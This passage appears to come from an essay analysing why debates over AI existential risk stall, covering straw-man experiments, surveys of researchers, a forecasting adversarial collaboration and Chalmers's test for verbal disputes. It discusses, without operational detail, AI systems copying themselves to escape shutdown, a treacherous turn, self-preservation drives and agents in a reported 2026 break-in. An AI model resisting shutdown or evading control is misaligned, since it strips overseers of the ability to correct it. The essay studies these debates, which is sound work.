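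Experiments have begun to show which distortions people notice. In *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) ran three experiments, with materials in French, that varied how a reply misrepresented a speaker. In the first, people found a straw man more acceptable when it attacked the speaker's argument than when it attacked the conclusion. Suppose someone says that a city should build cycle lanes because cycling keeps people healthy. The reply "So cycling cures every disease?" distorts the argument, while "So you want to ban cars?" distorts the conclusion. If the result carries over to this example, listeners would be more likely to accept the remark about diseases than the one about cars.

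In their second experiment, Schumann and colleagues studied connecting words such as *puisque* ("since"), which lets a speaker present a claim as something the opponent has already granted. In the third, people found a straw man more acceptable when it echoed what the original speaker had explicitly said than when it echoed something merely implied. The researchers concluded that the wording of a straw man affects how acceptable people find it.

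These results fit the six disputes fairly well. The degraded versions mostly keep the proponents' conclusion that advanced AI could be catastrophic but distort a reason for it. Several also repeat words that proponents used, such as "literalness" and "hours". The machine that Kaplan described, which comes alive and resents its treatment, resembles nothing that proponents argue, so listeners should find it easier to recognize as a distortion. But nobody seems to have run these experiments with arguments about AI, and people can find a reply acceptable without being persuaded by it.

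A larger difference between these experiments and a shared error is who fails to detect the distortion. According to Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2018), in *What makes a Straw Man efficient?*, a straw man succeeds when the audience fails to detect it. In a shared error, the person whose view has been distorted fails to detect it too. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, discusses people who fall for straw men of their own positions. This could happen with AI risk because many proponents probably learned the argument from a video or a popular book, so the short version may be the only one they have in mind when a critic attacks it.

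### Which mechanism fits which dispute

The table matches each dispute with the mechanism that fits it best, and gives the main reason for doubt.

| Dispute | Best fit | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal instructions | A teaching example outlives its caveats | Writers have reused the genie and the broom for decades with different lessons | Muehlhauser and Helm made the literal claim in a technical paper |
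| Overnight explosion | A teaching example outlives its caveats | Popular accounts kept the hours and dropped Yudkowsky's two-year version | Yudkowsky had proposed "weeks or hours" himself |
| Intelligence as one quantity | One word has two meanings | Once Aaronson described a superintelligence that wasn't omnipotent, the debate moved towards whether one could exist | Drawings of a single scale may have done as much as the word |
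| Malice | Critics meet the popular version first | LeCun and Zador named their article after the Terminator | They went on to dispute Russell's own example, which involves no malice |
| Misuse and misalignment | One phrase has two meanings, and time is short | Tegmark separated the risks in an interview and apparently mixed them on stage | This is a single debate, and the main record of it is an automatic summary |
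| Off switch | The reply accommodates the objection | The answer about copying accepts the critic's idea of when an AI is dangerous | Some proponents give better answers to the same question |

The evidence is strongest for the history of the teaching examples, because the texts are dated and anyone can compare them. But the caveats didn't always disappear by accident. Bostrom himself put the AI in a factory, and Urban wrote his overnight scenario to be vivid. "Outlives its caveats" is too kind a description when the example's author never wrote the caveat or added it only after critics objected.

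The evidence for the prediction about critics is mixed. Müller and Cannon worked from the academic literature and raised a different objection, that proponents rely on two kinds of intelligence. But Hibbard, who answered Yudkowsky directly, and Loosemore, who quoted proponents' papers at length, still attacked the idea of a machine that doesn't know what people mean. Reading the originals didn't lead them to a different target, partly because some of the originals made that claim.

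Definitions help, but often less than the people who propose them hope, because an ambiguous word can hide a disagreement as well as create one. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff removed a real confusion about speed but left him and Yudkowsky with a large disagreement about what will happen, roughly as the prediction would lead one to expect.

Time limits could plausibly lead proponents to accept a false assumption, but there is little evidence that they do. Russell and LeCun talked past each other on Facebook in 2019 with as much time and space as they wanted, and the reply about copying appears in an academic paper, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. A fair test would ask the same 20 proponents the same question twice, once with 15 seconds to answer and once with 500 words. If 12 of them accepted the false assumption in the short answer and only four did in the long one, the format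 would clearly matter. If the numbers were about equal, the proponents probably believed the assumption all along.

Of the five mechanisms, only accommodation directly explains why *both* sides accept a claim, but it has clear support only in the dispute over the off switch. In the other published exchanges, proponents usually noticed the false assumption and rejected it. Russell denied that his robot needed any hatred, and Aaronson denied that a superintelligence had to be omnipotent. These proponents were unusually well prepared and were answering in public, so accommodation may be much more common in unrecorded conversations.

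## Why the shared error lasts, and what happens when it is removed

The shared error about the off switch has persisted, even though well-prepared debaters usually notice and reject false assumptions, and their corrections should spread. Bostrom published a better answer, the treacherous turn, in 2014, but more than a decade later people were still arguing about whether an AI could be unplugged or could copy itself.

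### What keeps a shared error in place

Debaters often need to satisfy only people who already agree with them, and a shared error lets both sides do that. The critic's followers hear that anyone can unplug the machine, and the proponent's followers hear that it has already escaped, so neither group has much reason to object to how the question is framed.

Audiences for these events can be one-sided from the start, as the Munk audience was. In March 2026 Harvard hosted a talk and discussion about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after it. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. That audience probably wouldn't do much to challenge a speaker who gave a weak answer about the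 off switch.

*Deliberation and confidence change* cites experimental evidence that people become more confident in a claim after endorsing it. If so, a proponent who has often told audiences that the AI will copy itself may also become more confident in that answer than is justified.

Correcting the error takes time and can look like a retreat. A proponent who has answered that the AI could copy itself, and then sees that this concedes too much, has to withdraw the answer, explain what was wrong with the question and start again with whether anyone would notice the danger. Critics, many of whom already suspect proponents of switching arguments under pressure, can then accuse her of changing the subject. A critic who admits that unplugging the AI isn't the main issue gives up a popular objection and gains nothing unless the proponent drops the copying answer too. Neither wants to be the first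 to move to a better question, though both would benefit if they did so together.

Newcomers then learn the argument from the debate and come away thinking that the dispute over AI risk is about whether a machine will escape. Some of them go on to write columns or interview experts, and they ask the same question.

These explanations are plausible, but they rest mainly on reasoning about incentives. There is better evidence that many AI researchers don't know the technical terms that would help them notice a distortion.

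### What AI researchers know about the argument

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The response rate was roughly 10%.

Their opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

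Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's abstract overstates this by saying that only 21% "had heard of" the term, which shows how easily a finding can change even in its author's own summary.

Of the people familiar with *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

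That may be true, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry about AI may also lead people to learn the terms, rather than the other way around. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, and people probably apply for such fellowships because they are already worried. Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AIs, far more than knew the term "instrumental convergence".

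Field also gave each person a short text to read, such as a passage by Stuart Russell about alignment or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts' effects weren't statistically significant. Evidently, reading a better version of the argument for a few minutes isn't enough to change people's minds.

When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that people can turn off AIs that behave badly. Another named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Each respondent had noticed a distortion that helps the side they disagree with.

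Field drew the survey's statements from 42 of Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers, held in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of the researchers from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Several objections came up repeatedly:

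- Researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI.
- Testing will catch faults before anyone releases a system.
- Designers won't choose an objective that causes the problem.
- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect, and people aren't perfectly aligned with one another either.

Gates also asked whether such systems would have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. The most common objections were that designers would avoid objectives that created this incentive, and that humans or other AIs would supervise the system. Seventeen people said they were more concerned about misuse.

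Most of these objections apply to the full argument as well as to Gates's short version, and LeCun made similar ones to Russell in 2019. But the objection about choosing a good objective leaves out the possibility that training could give a system a goal no designer chose.

When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. A long conversation may therefore affect beliefs more than a short text does, though the two studies measured different things, and a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean greater concern.

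### Eight weeks of arguing about the same claim

If distortions caused most of the disagreement about AI risk, people who learned each other's real arguments should end up much closer together. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

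Nine of the 11 sceptics were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, and the other two were subject experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

Over the eight-week project, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. They argued on an online forum and questioned one another's forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each summarised the other's views and they looked for cruxes.

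The table gives the median answer in each group. "Existential catastrophe" here means extinction, or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
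| Chance that by 2100 AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one of several severe outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups hardly converged on the main question, and arguments made during the project explain only part of the small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than expected. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began.

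Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In a final survey, the participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's description of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents wrote. For example, both groups listed the sceptics' arguments that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct and that killing everyone is hard.

The match wasn't perfect. A reader of the institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that humanity's *survival* also requires many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one participant making it, so it may not have come up much. And in the final survey, one sceptic still argued that AI was just as likely to become "benevolent" as "malevolent". That treats the danger as a question of malice, so the project had not removed every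 distortion.

The way the institute chose the sceptics also made a lasting disagreement likely. They had all taken part in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks and had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, so anyone the arguments had already persuaded wouldn't have qualified.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't often end with one side adopting the other's view either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars were mostly arguing about experiments, whereas the forecasters were predicting events up to 77 years away.

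### The search for cruxes

The institute and the participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

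This effect is small, partly for mathematical reasons. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If a sceptic at 0.1% saw a 10% chance of moving to 1%, that possibility alone would account for the full 0.1%, and every other possible estimate would have to be zero. So a sceptic with a very low estimate can't consistently expect to become much more worried, though a surprising result could still change their estimate a lot.

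The groups were also unsure about different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence that would settle an important question for one group might therefore matter little to the other. Several popular topics, including AI's effects on the economy over the next few years, were weak cruxes for both.

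People can also interpret the same result differently. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that, on a question about whether an AI would resist shutdown, a worried participant might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine something harmless that technically counted as resistance. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 could easily divide people this way, because the attack was more alarming than the agents' main motive for it.

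For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own colleagues would change their minds. Rosenberg et al. think this is probably because participants would see it as a sign of new evidence if people they trust changed their minds, not because participants wanted to fit in. But if everyone waits for trusted colleagues to change their minds first, opinions could stay the same for a long time.

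### What the two teams agreed on in 2025

The joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025 was instead an attempt to find agreement between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft. The others rewrote it several times until they felt it represented their views.

The statement lists 11 points of agreement, including the one about when AI would stop being "normal". Both teams thought that AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still botch booking a flight to Paris in 2029. They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not let current ones control things like nuclear weapons or government decisions.

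Both teams also supported policies such as independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubted it would happen.

The two teams still disagreed about how well benchmark scores predict useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the *AI 2027* team thought that AI's remaining flaws would probably disappear within ten. The *AI 2027* team also expected controls that don't depend on alignment to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman, but Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in them.

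Agreement between opponents doesn't make a claim true. Both teams wrote that AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods" until strong AGI arrives. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff were already using a model designed for long tasks, so the claim looks doubtful unless "long" means much longer than those tasks.

### Chalmers's test for verbal disputes

The joint statement made progress partly by defining its terms. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a more general method. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises only because the parties disagree about what a word means.

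His main example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but never gets from its front to its back. Once people see the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

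Chalmers's test has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without those words that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, it is part of the dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree about the original claim.
3. If there is such a sentence, the parties have a real disagreement and can argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was only about the word.

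Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that no other words can express the disagreement. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would make a real moral dispute impossible to state. He also stresses that the same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another.

People debating whether there will be an intelligence explosion could agree not to use the terms "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "foom". The proponent might then say they expect the process to take two years. One critic might object only to the idea that it could happen overnight, while another might think that bottlenecks will slow each round of improvement.

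| Claim without the banned words | Proponent | Critic of the speed | Critic of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will go from human level to far beyond it in a week | No | No | No |
| Once AI does all AI research, each doubling of its capability will take less time than the last | Yes | Yes | No |

The proponent and the first critic give the same answers, so they were arguing about a word. The proponent and the second critic disagree about the second claim, essentially whether Ord's return on research effort is above 1. If they agreed on that, they would probably agree about the explosion too. They might also mean different things by "capability", in which case they could stop using that word and repeat the test.

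The test doesn't catch every shared error. In the off-switch exchange, both sides know what "unplug" means. If they couldn't use the word, the critic would still say that people could cut the power to every computer running the AI, and the proponent would still deny it. They have a real disagreement, but settling it wouldn't show whether the AI was dangerous. Someone has to compare the exchange with the reference version to notice this.

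### How much the distortions matter

This evidence could mean that the distortions never mattered much. After eight weeks, the forecasters understood each other fairly well and still disagreed by a factor of more than 150. The joint statement was written by people who say they "(wildly!) disagree" about the long-term future. *Why They Disagree* also supports this reading. It compared what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about existential risk from AI, and found that about 40% of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists concerned causes and effects, 26% concerned forecasts, and only about 4% concerned definitions.

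That last figure probably understates the problem. The study counted a disagreement only where two speakers made incompatible claims about the same thing, so it would have missed any false assumption that both accepted. It also compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, and found that one person could consistently hold both in 18% of the pairs.

A commenter on the forecasting project argued that when a long, complicated argument fails to persuade smart people with good predictive records, it is probably not a good argument. This is a reasonable challenge to proponents, because the sceptics had heard much more than a slogan. But most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about events no more than two years away, and nobody knows how well that skill extends to forecasts for 2100.

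On the other reading, removing the distortions makes the real disagreement visible. Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought there was about a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond humans, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. More generally, the sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group compared advanced AI to the arrival of humans, who wiped out many less intelligent species.

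The second reading fits the evidence better, but making a disagreement visible doesn't necessarily make it smaller. Among people who have studied the subject for months, distortions seem to explain little of the disagreement. They may matter more to people new to the subject, since about half of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting effect from a single conversation. Neither project had a comparison group that spent as much time on the distorted versions, so it is hard to tell how much difference the better arguments made.

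The remaining gap may also matter less for policy than one might expect from the numbers. The two teams in the joint statement supported many of the same measures despite very different forecasts. One sceptic in the forecasting project thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".
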